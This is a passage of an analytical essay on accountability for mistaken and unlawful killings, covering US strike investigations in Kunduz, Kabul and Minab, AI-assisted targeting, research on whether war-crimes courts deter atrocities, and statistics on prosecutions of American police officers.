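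Almost nobody is punished partly because an air force divides the work of a strike among many people. An analyst watches video and reports what seems to be a fighter. Someone else matches the report to a building, a lawyer assesses the facts as the staff have presented them, a commander approves the strike, and a crew releases the weapon on the coordinates they receive. Afterwards each of them can say, often truthfully, that the error was someone else's. The crew trusted the coordinates and the commander trusted the analyst, who may have been looking at a grainy picture chosen by someone on an earlier shift. A prosecutor has to find one person who knew enough to be guilty, but the relevant knowledge may have been spread across several people.

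Hathaway and Khan then ask whether errors are still mistakes if they recur in predictable ways and nobody studies or corrects them. The word fits a single misreading of a map much better than it fits a strike on a house that nobody watched long enough to see that children lived there, when reports of ninety-nine similar strikes are already on file.

The argument is persuasive about institutions, but it may make individuals harder to convict. An error caused largely by bad databases or habitual haste is less the fault of the person on duty. The natural defendant would be a senior officer who knew of the pattern and let it continue. But command responsibility requires that subordinates committed a crime, and if each strike was an honest mistake, they did not. Unless a court accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt, a commander could oversee many such errors without being liable for any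 of them.

The assessments are also limited as evidence. When one did not find wrongdoing, the investigator may have been lenient or the crew blameless, and most of the files contain too little detail to tell which. The assessments do show that the military had the means to notice patterns in its own conduct and did not treat them as a matter for discipline.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 staff, patients and relatives. Its crew had been looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing, and a fault had cut off their data links. After they moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates they had been given pointed to an open field, so they picked the hospital, the large building nearby that best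 fitted a spoken description of their target.

The charity had sent the military its coordinates days before. About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters the location they were about to hit. It matched an entry on the list of protected sites, but nobody compared the two. The charity's staff phoned the military about ten minutes into the attack, and by the military's own account the gunship kept firing for almost twenty more minutes.

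An Army general from outside the command led the investigation, and Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The investigators found that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the laws of war. But General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, said that there had been no war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. His conclusion is defensible under the Rome Statute's test but more doubtful under the test in Galić's case, since the crew fired for half an hour on a building they had picked out by description. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an international fact-finding commission to examine such questions, but the American and Afghan governments would not consent.

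Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative sanctions ranging from counselling to removal from command. None faced criminal charges, and the Pentagon withheld their names. This was a severe response compared with the responses to the other strikes considered here.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, American drone operators followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours. They thought the driver was preparing another bomb. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in his car held water. Their missile killed him and nine others, seven of them children, in his family's courtyard.

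The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first called the strike "righteous". Reporters from *The New York Times* then traced Ahmadi's movements and showed that he had been running errands, and a week later the Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and found no breach of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias among people who expected an attack and took each stop the car made as more evidence of one. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss unless you were looking for one.

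Said described his findings to reporters, but the Pentagon kept the report classified. The newspaper later went to court and obtained the video and, in 2023, part of an earlier investigation. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted two senior commanders' advice to punish nobody. His spokesman described a breakdown in process and denied that negligence had caused it.

The Kabul strike is a hard case for anyone who wants more prosecutions. The operators had a credible warning of an attack, and another bomb might have killed many people. It's also hard to name the person who was reckless. Said's diagnosis was that a group of people talked one another into a belief. The threat of punishment might be a poor way to prevent that, but a colleague assigned to argue the other side might have caught the mistake. Said recommended changes of that sort.

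### Minab, 2026

A far deadlier error followed five years later, on 28 February 2026, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day of American operations against Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that archived copies of the school's website place it beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Just Security points out that buildings used by the Corps's navy were a lawful target.

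Accounts agree on the date and place, and that many children died, but published death tolls range from more than 150 to 182. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 dead. In July, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The accounts differ much more on the number of children than on the total.

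Almost everything else comes from anonymous officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon has not released. They told reporters in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. One official later told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the building, once part of a naval facility, was still labelled a military target in the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding when that coding reached Central Command. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises later reporting on how the label survived. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool with no connection to the official target database. Others reviewed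 the site several times without correcting the label. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement is years late, and federal auditors had warned about the system in 2020.

Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software also displayed alerts that the intelligence was old, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If they are right, knowledge scattered across the institution explains only part of what went wrong at Minab. It's also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a war, according to The Decoder.

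Those alerts are the most likely basis for a charge of recklessness, because a person who dismisses a warning that information is out of date accepts some risk of being wrong. The defence would answer that an out-of-date file doesn't show that the target is a school, and that a targeting officer who saw the same alert on hundreds of valid targets would soon stop thinking about it. A court would need to know what the alert said and how often it appeared.

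### Did AI choose the school?

The role of AI is also uncertain. The military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude model, to propose targets, and the system reportedly suggested about 1,000 on the first day. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war. In March, officials quoted in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common human error was to blame. By September, a Bloomberg investigation listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's findings, but its headline goes well beyond them.

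Both accounts can be right. People had mislabelled the building years earlier, and Kaine (2026), a senator on the Armed Services Committee, wrote that it was on a preselected list that officials kept revalidating. No published evidence shows that software picked it. But a system that helps a headquarters prepare a thousand targets in a day, a pace that commanders chose, also leaves its staff less time to check that each target's database entry is still correct. If that happened here, AI made an existing human error more likely to lead to a strike.

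There were also fewer staff who might have slowed them down. After Kabul and Khan's reporting, the Pentagon had set up new offices in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, but Bowman and colleagues report that it had cut back that work before the war.

### An unreleased report

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Asked later whether anyone would be held to account, he replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to an NBC report reposted as RSN's *Pentagon*. The investigators reportedly sent their findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Pentagon said it was still ongoing. One official's explanation was that the failures went back years and had many layers. That is plausible, but it would also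 be true of nearly every strike in Khan's files.

A defence bill in the Senate would withhold much of the travel budget of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until he hands over the Minab school report and others, WOKV noted. In October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not confirmed this by 16 October, when *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026) reported that the findings were unreleased and that the department had not publicly accepted responsibility. As of early December, there appears to have been no news of a release or of discipline against anyone involved.

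It is not yet known whether anyone will be sanctioned for Minab. The report on Kunduz was published almost seven months after the attack, and by December more than nine months had passed since the school in Minab was hit. Investigators also work under superiors who signal what they want found. Researchers who interviewed service members about such inquiries wrote in Just Security that these signals can shape both what an investigation covers and how it ends.

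### Twenty seconds of approval

In all three American strikes, people spent hours or years on the target. Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza involved almost no human review. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about the system, which scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found an error rate of 10%. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data for each person.

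The analysts' 20-second review was therefore the only check between a score and a strike. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds a name, five people working eight-hour days could approve all 37,000 names in little more than a working week. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people named were not militants.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers are right, the brief approval attached a person's name to each strike without giving that person the means to find an error.

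Responsibility then spreads much as Hathaway and Khan describe, except that people can also blame the software. The analyst followed a procedure that superiors had approved, and the superiors relied on the sample. The engineers built a tool that was right nine times in ten, but they did not decide how to handle its errors. The pilot had no reason to know that a score was used to choose the target.

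The officers who adopted the procedure seem most to blame, because they alone knew the error rate and could have changed the rules. They could foresee with near certainty that some people on the list were civilians, but by their figures the target of any single strike was probably a militant. Criminal law judges attacks one at a time, and no international court has settled whether a known error rate across thousands of attacks can amount to intent, or to recklessness about each victim. This question matters more for machines than for soldiers, because an army can measure a program's error rate before using it.

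### Where machine errors would fall

In Sparrow's example, an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers on purpose. A human pilot who did that would be committing an obvious crime, and if states reliably punished such pilots, replacing them with machines would remove real accountability. But engineers and armies expect autonomous weapons to make errors more like the one at Kunduz, such as misidentifying a civilian car as a military one or relying on an outdated map. When people make those mistakes, the law usually excuses them, and the institutions involved have seldom brought the lesser charges that remain. The responsibility gap is therefore already widest for such mistakes, even when no autonomous weapon is involved.

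A machine could still widen the responsibility gap. An investigator at Minab can look for the officer who clicked past a warning, and commanders disciplined sixteen people over Kunduz. If software matched the target and released the weapon with nobody in between, some of those people would have had no part in the strike. People would still have chosen the data, set the acceptable error rate and decided how fast to work, but investigators of strikes carried out by humans have been least inclined to name the people who make those decisions.

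## Do war-crimes trials deter?

Criminal law excuses most mistaken killings, so the threat of a trial has a better chance of preventing deliberate ones. Governments created international courts with deliberate atrocities in mind. The UN Security Council set up the Yugoslav tribunal in 1993, during a war, partly in the hope of restraining those fighting it. Political scientists have since compared dozens of countries to find out whether such courts save lives. Their results are more favourable than one would expect from so few convictions, but they often conflict. Hardly any of the results concern the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

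### How a distant court might restrain fighters

The ICC has no police force and depends on governments to arrest its suspects. Jo and Simmons (2016) argue in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* that the court can still influence fighters in several ways, the simplest being fear of prison. Vicente Castaño, a Colombian paramilitary leader, reportedly demobilised partly because he feared ICC prosecution. Dancy (2024) describes in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* how the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum warned ninety commanders at a meeting in 2002 that the court might prosecute them. Suspects who avoid arrest also have fewer countries where they can retire.

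The court also gives governments a reason to hold their own trials. It can take a case only if the state concerned is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely, so a government can keep its officers from being tried in The Hague by investigating them itself. Dancy and Florencia Montal found that ICC investigations led to more domestic prosecutions for human rights abuses. But a government can satisfy the court without punishing anyone. Britain's special inquiries into its troops' conduct in Iraq produced no prosecutions, yet they were enough to keep the ICC from opening a full investigation.

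A government or rebel group that is accused can also lose aid, allies or recruits. Jo and Simmons call this social deterrence. It can work even if nobody goes to prison, but only on people who need the approval of someone who cares about the crime. Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto won Kenya's 2013 election on a joint ticket while both faced ICC charges, after campaigning against foreign intervention.

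### Prosecutions in national courts

The best-known evidence that trials reduce abuse comes mostly from national courts. *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries* (Kim and Sikkink, 2010) covers 100 countries that had recently changed regime, ended a civil war or become independent. It compares each country's record of prosecuting officials with annual scores for repression, including torture, killings and disappearances. Countries that prosecuted had less repression afterwards, and prosecutions in one country also seemed to reduce repression in others.

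Kim and Sikkink's follow-up, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012), found improvements after prosecutions in general, not only after convictions. The link was especially strong for torture. One explanation is that being tried is itself a serious penalty, as Nagin argues about arrest. Another is that a new government that wants to stop torture will both prosecute torturers and give the police different orders. Kim and Sikkink's comparison can't fully separate these explanations. Their scores also describe whole states, so they don't show whether soldiers in combat behaved better.

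### The ICC and the killing of civilians

Jo and Simmons tested whether the ICC deters the killing of civilians. They chose 101 countries that had fought at least one civil war since 1945, because atrocities were a real possibility there. They followed these countries from 1989 to 2011, which covered the 13 years before the court opened and its first ten years. For each year they counted the civilians whom government forces or rebel groups had deliberately killed, using a database built from media reports. They estimated how the number changed with the court's reach and activity, allowing for other influences such as democracy and whether a civil war was under way.

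The table shows their estimates for a government that would otherwise have killed 100 civilians.

| Change | Estimated number killed |
|---|---|
| The country joins the ICC | 53 |
| The ICC takes one more action a year worldwide, such as opening an investigation or issuing a warrant, over three years | 57 |
| The country moves one step up a four-point scale of domestic law on international crimes | 61 |

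They also found signs of social deterrence. In countries that had joined the court, governments killed fewer civilians as human rights groups multiplied, and fewer still if they received a lot of foreign aid. Neither the groups nor the aid made much difference in countries that had not joined.

These are large effects for a court that had issued no verdict before the last stages of the study. The main reason for doubt is that governments choose whether to join. One that has decided to stop killing civilians has little to lose by joining, while one that is planning a massacre can stay out. Jo and Simmons adjusted for this by matching countries that joined with similar ones that did not, but they concede that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Another weakness is that the figure for the court's activity is the same for every country in a given year, so anything else that changed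 worldwide as the court became busier could have had the same effect.

The results for rebels were weaker, and they weakened further when the political scientist Michael Broache found duplicate entries in the data. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction under the same title. In the corrected results, an extra ICC action was associated with about 11% fewer killings by rebels, compared with 17% in the original, and the result was only marginally significant. Rebels in countries that had joined the court killed about 70% more civilians than rebels elsewhere. Joining may not have caused this, since a government losing control of a rebellion might join to have the rebels prosecuted. But if governments' motives for joining can distort the figures for rebels that much, they could also distort the figures for governments.

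### Later studies

Dancy analysed nearly every country from 1989 to 2020, comparing each one with itself over time. Joining the ICC made no clear difference to the number of civilians killed, though he counted killings by governments and rebels together. But countries under ICC investigation had about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year than his model would otherwise predict. That is seven times the average yearly number of deaths for all countries, so a few very violent places must account for much of the reduction.

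Timing could explain some of this drop. Prosecutors tend to step in when killing is at its worst, and extreme violence often subsides whatever they do. Dancy left Rwanda's 1994 genocide out of the analysis because the UN created the Rwandan tribunal just after the worst of the killing, so including it made international courts look enormously effective. The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in other countries, and excluding Rwanda in 1994 does not correct for that.

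Dancy also argues that prison sentences prevent atrocities by expressing condemnation rather than by causing fear. He found that more and longer sentences were associated with fewer killings in the convicted person's country, the surrounding region and the world. He reasons that sentences come too late to add much to the fear of arrest, so they must work by changing what people consider acceptable. The worldwide result is weak support for this. The worldwide sentencing total is the same for every country in a given year, so his 5,409 observations contain only 32 different values for it, and because it is a running total, it can never fall. An earlier study of the Yugoslav tribunal, which Dancy cites, also linked sentences to fewer abuses but attributed the reduction to the certainty of arrest.

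Researchers studying the same conflict sometimes disagree about what happened. In 2012 the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese rebel leader, of using child soldiers. Jo and Simmons report that another Congolese group, M23, then promised to respect the laws of war and seems to have committed fewer crimes. Broache found that child recruitment and atrocities increased around the time of the conviction, and that violence declined only when Bosco Ntaganda, another rebel leader, surrendered the following year. Courtney Hillebrecht used daily records of the conflict in Libya to show that fighters treated civilians better immediately after the court issued statements and warrants. James Meernik used the same database and found that deadly repression of protests had grown over the years in several countries under investigation. Both could be right if the effect of the court's announcements soon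 fades, as the effect of drink-driving patrols did in Stockton.

Studies also disagree about whom the court restrains. Jo and Simmons found more effect on governments, but Jacqueline McAllister's 2023 study of African civil wars found signs of an effect only on rebels, whom the court has found easier to arrest. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jo and Simmons's result for governments depends heavily on which countries joined the court, while McAllister looked at what the court did during wars. After the correction, both suggest that rebels respond to the court's actions, if they respond at all. *Without an army* (2023) found that indictments reduced atrocities by armed groups linked to the people indicted, which is evidence of specific deterrence. Broache and Juhi Kore, however, found that ICC intervention may even increase sexual violence by government forces.

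### When the threat of trial prolongs a war

A leader who expects to be arrested after a war has a reason to keep fighting. In Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, Alyssa Prorok summarises her study of civil wars in 48 countries during the ICC's first 11 years. She found that the court's involvement did not help end wars, and that it prolonged them when leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. In 2008 Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, did not attend the signing of a peace agreement because he feared arrest. Uganda had offered his group's leaders an amnesty, but the ICC insisted that Uganda was still obliged to help arrest them.

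Leaders in danger at home may see The Hague as the safer option. Ntaganda walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to be transferred to the ICC after fighting within M23 put his life at risk. Prorok thinks the court both reduces atrocities and prolongs some wars, but does not want it abolished. In *Trials and Errors*, Snyder and Vinjamuri argue that the tribunals for Yugoslavia and central Africa "utterly failed to deter subsequent abuses", and that amnesties have often achieved more because powerful people cooperate with them.

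Such critics claim that a court is too weak to deter crimes but strong enough to prolong wars. Jo and Simmons call this inconsistent, but the two claims are compatible because they concern different people. A commander who has not yet committed a crime can avoid prosecution by behaving well, but the risk is small, so it is only a weak reason to obey the law. A leader with an ICC warrant faces a much larger risk that good behaviour will not remove, which is a strong reason to avoid surrender.

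### What worked in Macedonia

Several conflicts in the former Yugoslavia fell under one court, so researchers can compare them. Discussing her research in The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020), McAllister argues that a tribunal is most likely to restrain an armed group when other states help it pursue suspects, the group depends on supporters with liberal values, and the group's leaders control their troops. Leaders who do not depend on such supporters may not care about an indictment, and leaders who do not control their troops cannot stop the killing even if they want to.

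McAllister found no deterrence in Croatia, Bosnia or Kosovo. In July 1995, just over two years after the tribunal's creation, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. They had little reason to fear arrest. Wesley Clark, NATO's commander during the Kosovo war, recalls on the podcast that before American troops entered Bosnia after the war, their government had decided they would not hunt for suspects. That policy changed in the summer of 1997, but the arrests in Bosnia did not prevent the later atrocities in Kosovo.

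In Macedonia, where ethnic Albanian rebels fought the government in 2001, McAllister did find restraint. Tribunal staff arrived early and had NATO's support, and some fighters held back because they feared being accused of war crimes. Both sides still committed atrocities. The war was also much smaller, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was due to the court. McAllister points out that small wars are common, so these conditions may recur more often than the failures in Bosnia suggest.

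The human rights scholar Kate Cronin-Furman is more doubtful. In *Managing Expectations* (2013), she argues that international courts catch too few people and punish them too lightly to deter most of those responsible for mass atrocities. Leaders who order massacres often do so to win a war or stay in power, and a small chance of prison is unlikely to outweigh that. She thinks courts are more likely to deter commanders who merely tolerate their troops' crimes, because they gain less from those crimes. But courts find these commanders the hardest to convict, as Bemba's acquittal showed.

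McAllister and Cronin-Furman disagree mainly about how often the conditions for deterrence occur. Neither expects a court to restrain a leader who sees atrocities as essential and doesn't need foreign approval.

### Training, leadership and discipline

Armies have ways to restrain soldiers that courts lack. A sergeant can see what a platoon is doing and punish someone the same evening, so punishment is more certain and much faster. But soldiers can hide crimes from their superiors or agree to say nothing. In a 2006 survey of more than 1,700 American soldiers and marines in Iraq, conducted by the Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Most had been trained in ethics, yet more than a quarter had faced situations in which they did not know what to do.

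Better training may help. Warner and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, evaluated a programme for an American brigade in Iraq, in which officers and sergeants used film clips to lead discussions. They surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 afterwards. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14% to 5%, and the share who would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the training may have taught soldiers which answers their superiors wanted. Since the soldiers' own leaders ran the sessions, some of the change may also have come from seeing those leaders take the subject seriously, rather than from the lessons. Exposure to intense combat predicted misconduct better than anything else in the survey.

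Amelia Hoover Green's *The Commander's Dilemma* (2016) examines armed groups in El Salvador's civil war. Commanders need people who will kill on command and otherwise refrain, and they can't watch everyone. She argues that the left-wing guerrillas restrained their fighters partly through political education, which gave them reasons to behave well when nobody was looking. A UN truth commission attributed about 85% of the abuses reported to it to the state and its allies, and about 5% to the guerrillas. But the guerrillas also relied on villagers for food and information, which gave them practical reasons to treat villagers well.

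The International Committee of the Red Cross has changed its view of what restrains fighters. Its 2004 study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, favoured strict orders and effective sanctions over moral persuasion. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018) concluded that the law has more influence when fighters regard its values as their own. Discipline alone is unreliable because disciplined soldiers obey criminal orders as well as lawful ones. The killers at Srebrenica were carrying out an organised operation, and in Jo and Simmons's corrected data, more disciplined rebel groups did not clearly kill fewer civilians.

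None of this research compares training or leadership with the threat of a trial, so it does not establish which restrains soldiers more. The two also depend on each other. If training makes soldiers more willing to report crimes, it makes punishment more certain, because many crimes now go unreported.

### The ICC in 2025 and 2026

The ICC has had some success since these studies. In March 2025, police in Manila arrested Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, and put him on a plane to The Hague to face charges over killings in his campaign against drugs. That October the court convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader from Darfur in Sudan, of crimes committed more than two decades earlier, and later sentenced him to 20 years. By the end of 2025, the court had convicted nine people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, not counting Bemba.

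Both men had lost their protection at home. Kushayb surrendered after the fall of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, and Duterte's family had broken with his successor. People still in power have been harder to bring to trial. Global Issues' *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (2026) mentions the 2023 warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and the 2024 warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Mongolia welcomed Putin in September 2024 and Hungary welcomed Netanyahu in April 2025, although both countries were members of the court and had a duty to arrest them. In January 2025, Italy arrested a Libyan police commander wanted for torture and murder, but flew him home two days later.

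The United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court, first imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and ten other officials, eight of them judges, according to BIICL's *What next for the International Criminal Court after ouster of its prosecutor*. In July 2026 it announced a campaign to "dismantle" the threat it sees in the court. A week later the court's members voted 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions, to remove Khan for sexual misconduct, which he denies, according to Just Security's *The Future of the Int'l Criminal Court*. *ICC ousts chief prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct* (Valderama, 2026) reported that his removal did not stop the case against Duterte. But Venezuela announced its withdrawal from the court within hours, and Chad, citing an American request, became the fifth country with plans to leave.

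On 9 October 2026 the United States announced sanctions against the whole International Criminal Court. The dispute is over whether the court can try citizens of countries that have not joined it, including American troops (van den Berg, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, Reuters, 2026). The members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of sanctions on officials and visa restrictions. On 7 December they unanimously approved terms for talks with Washington. Reuters reports that the sanctions are due on 7 April and could cripple the court.

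The effect on the perceived certainty of punishment probably depends on the potential offender. An American or Israeli officer has good reason to think that the risk of an ICC trial, already small, has become smaller. A Congolese rebel has no superpower to retaliate against the court on his behalf, but he would also benefit if it ran out of money or lost access to banking. Duterte's arrest gives presidents who fear prosecution a reason to choose loyal successors, and could make them more reluctant to step down.

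Dancy asks why powerful politicians would campaign against a court they did not fear. The American campaign suggests that Washington takes the court seriously. But a government can respond to the threat of prosecution by attacking the prosecutor, without changing how its soldiers behave.

### Who responds to the threat

War-crimes trials seem most likely to deter governments that need foreign aid or approval and face pressure from human rights groups at home. The evidence for this covers deliberate killing and repression, and part of the apparent effect may come from reforms that would have happened anyway. Among rebels, trials seem most likely to deter groups whose leaders control their troops, need outside support and have seen the court pursue people like them.

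The threat of trial is unlikely to deter leaders who already have a warrant against them or who think mass killing is how they will win, and it may make some of them fight longer. Commanders who tolerate abuses without ordering them should be easier to deter, but no study has measured the effect on them separately.

The research on trials provides almost no evidence about whether they deter ordinary soldiers in well-equipped armies. The large studies count civilians killed in each country, so they cannot detect whether a gunner or drone operator held back for fear of a court-martial. Jo and Simmons's data also exclude civilians killed by accident in attacks on military targets. The limited evidence about these soldiers comes mainly from surveys of training and attitudes, which measure what soldiers say they did or would do.

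## How often police are prosecuted for killings

American police kill more than 1,000 people a year. The evidence is usually much better than it was in Haditha or Gaza, and often includes video. But prosecutors bring charges over only 1% to 3% of these deaths, according to figures from the research project Mapping Police Violence that Kaste (2023) reported in *Are more police officers facing prosecution?* Many of the killings are lawful, but nobody knows how many.

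### From a death to a verdict

A killing by an American police officer usually leads to two inquiries. Detectives, who may come from the same department or from a state agency, look for evidence of a crime. Internal investigators examine whether the officer broke the department's rules, and they can order the officer to answer questions or be dismissed. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has barred prosecutors from using answers obtained under that threat, so a poorly handled internal inquiry can damage a criminal case. Australian prosecutors faced the same restriction after the Brereton inquiry. About 20 US states give officers extra protection during questioning (Puddister and McNabb 2021, *When the Police Break the Law*).

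The detectives' file then goes to the local prosecutor, whom county voters usually elect. The prosecutor can close the case or seek a charge. In many states a serious charge goes first to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who meet in secret and decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. They normally hear only the evidence the prosecutor presents. If they indict the officer, a jury hears the case, or a judge alone if the officer gives up the right to a jury.

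Police officers can be charged within weeks of a killing. On 30 May 2026, Louisville police sent Nathan Stotts to look for a naked man after a report that three women had been assaulted. His body camera shows Martin Nitzken sitting in the street, then getting up and walking towards him. Stotts tells him to stop and fires once. Stotts resigned, and 16 days after the shooting a grand jury charged him with manslaughter and reckless homicide, according to Lovan (2026), in *Former Louisville police officer charged with manslaughter in fatal shooting*.

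The federal government can also charge officers with violating a victim's civil rights, but it must prove that they did so wilfully, and it rarely brings such charges. Word In Black's *Trump Won't Punish Abusive Cops, But BLM Isn't Over Yet* (2025) describes one successful prosecution, of Brett Hankison, who fired blindly into Breonna Taylor's home during the Louisville raid in which other officers killed her. The Justice Department under President Trump asked for a one-day sentence, but the judge gave him 33 months.

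### What counts as reasonable force

The main legal test comes from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, had hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and Graham's foot was broken during the stop. The Court held that force is lawful if a reasonable officer at the scene could have used it. Judges should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. They must allow for how quickly officers make such decisions and must not rely on hindsight. The officer's motives are irrelevant.

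State criminal law defines murder, whereas *Graham* was a civil suit for damages. But state rules on police force often resemble the *Graham* test, and lawyers argue over that test in criminal trials. In early 2025, Police Magazine reported that an officer had asked to delay his criminal trial until the Supreme Court decided another civil case, *Barnes v. Felix*. The Court ruled in *Barnes* that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting as well as the moment of danger. It did not decide how much it matters if the officer created the danger.

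This test is stricter than the law on soldiers' mistakes, which excuses an honest error however foolish, because a police officer's fear must also be reasonable. In July 2024 Sean Grayson, an Illinois sheriff's deputy, shot Sonya Massey in her kitchen after she had called the police for help. She was holding a pot of hot water, and he said he feared she would scald him. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, which it could do if it thought his fear was genuine but unreasonable. Illinois Times reported that the offence carries four to 20 years in prison, or probation, whereas a first-degree conviction would have meant at least 45 years.

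Grayson's trial also shows why prosecutors depend on other officers. A second deputy, who had drawn his gun too, first wrote that he had feared the water. Weeks later he told investigators that he had feared Grayson's behaviour instead. Prosecutors needed this changed account and the camera footage because the only other witness was dead.

### Charges and convictions

The standard count comes from Philip Stinson, a former police officer who is now a criminologist at Bowling Green State University. Working mainly from news reports, his team counts the state and local officers whom prosecutors have charged with murder or manslaughter for fatally shooting someone on duty. The table gives running totals since the start of 2005.

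| Date of count | Officers charged | Officers convicted of any crime |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 104 | 35 |
| 2020 | 121 | 44 |
| January 2023 | 171 | 55 |
| November 2025 | 211 | 73 |

Writers still quote the 2020 figures, often as the number of officers charged and convicted over "killings", but the figures exclude federal agents and officers who killed without a gun. The table therefore omits the best-known conviction of an American police officer, that of Derek Chauvin, who murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck.

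Police fatally shoot roughly 1,000 people a year, so by late 2025 about one officer had been charged for every 100 deaths and one convicted for nearly every 300. The conviction ratio will rise a little, since 40 cases were still open. Of the 171 concluded cases, 43% ended in a conviction, often for a lesser offence than the original charge. Only 11 officers were convicted of murder. Their prison sentences averaged 15 years, compared with four and a half for officers convicted of lesser crimes.

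A broader study by the law professor Rachel Moran, which Berman (2025) introduces in *Police Prosecution Outcomes*, covers all known prosecutions of nonfederal officers over on-duty homicides between 2013 and 2023, whatever the cause of death. Moran told Word In Black that 281 officers had been prosecuted and that about 1.6% of police homicides led to a prosecution. Since 281 officers would be nearly 3% of some 10,000 deaths, the 1.6% is presumably the share of deaths that led to charges, with several officers charged over some of them. Word In Black's introduction wrongly says the 281 officers had gone to prison.

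None of these figures measures the share of unlawful killings that prosecutors pursue. Jessica Huff, a criminologist, told PolitiFact that nobody has good enough data to say how many fatal shootings were crimes. About 83% of the people police shoot dead are armed, and 6%, or about 60 people a year, are known to be unarmed. That is several times the number of officers charged, but it is a poor estimate of the number of unlawful killings. An officer can reasonably mistake a phone for a gun, and can also commit a crime by shooting someone who has a knife but threatens nobody.

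### Did charging change after George Floyd?

Prosecutors charge more officers than they used to, and the increase began before Floyd's death in 2020. Stinson told Kaste that the number rose after 2014, the year of the protests over Michael Brown's death in Ferguson, Missouri. Until about then, he told Illinois Times, investigators and prosecutors had mostly assumed that a police shooting was justified. The number rose again around 2020. Judging by the running totals, prosecutors charged an average of about seven officers a year up to mid-2019, 19 a year from then until early 2023, and 14 a year since. The peak was 21 officers in 2021, according to Axios' *Murder charges against San Antonio officers are unusual* (2023).

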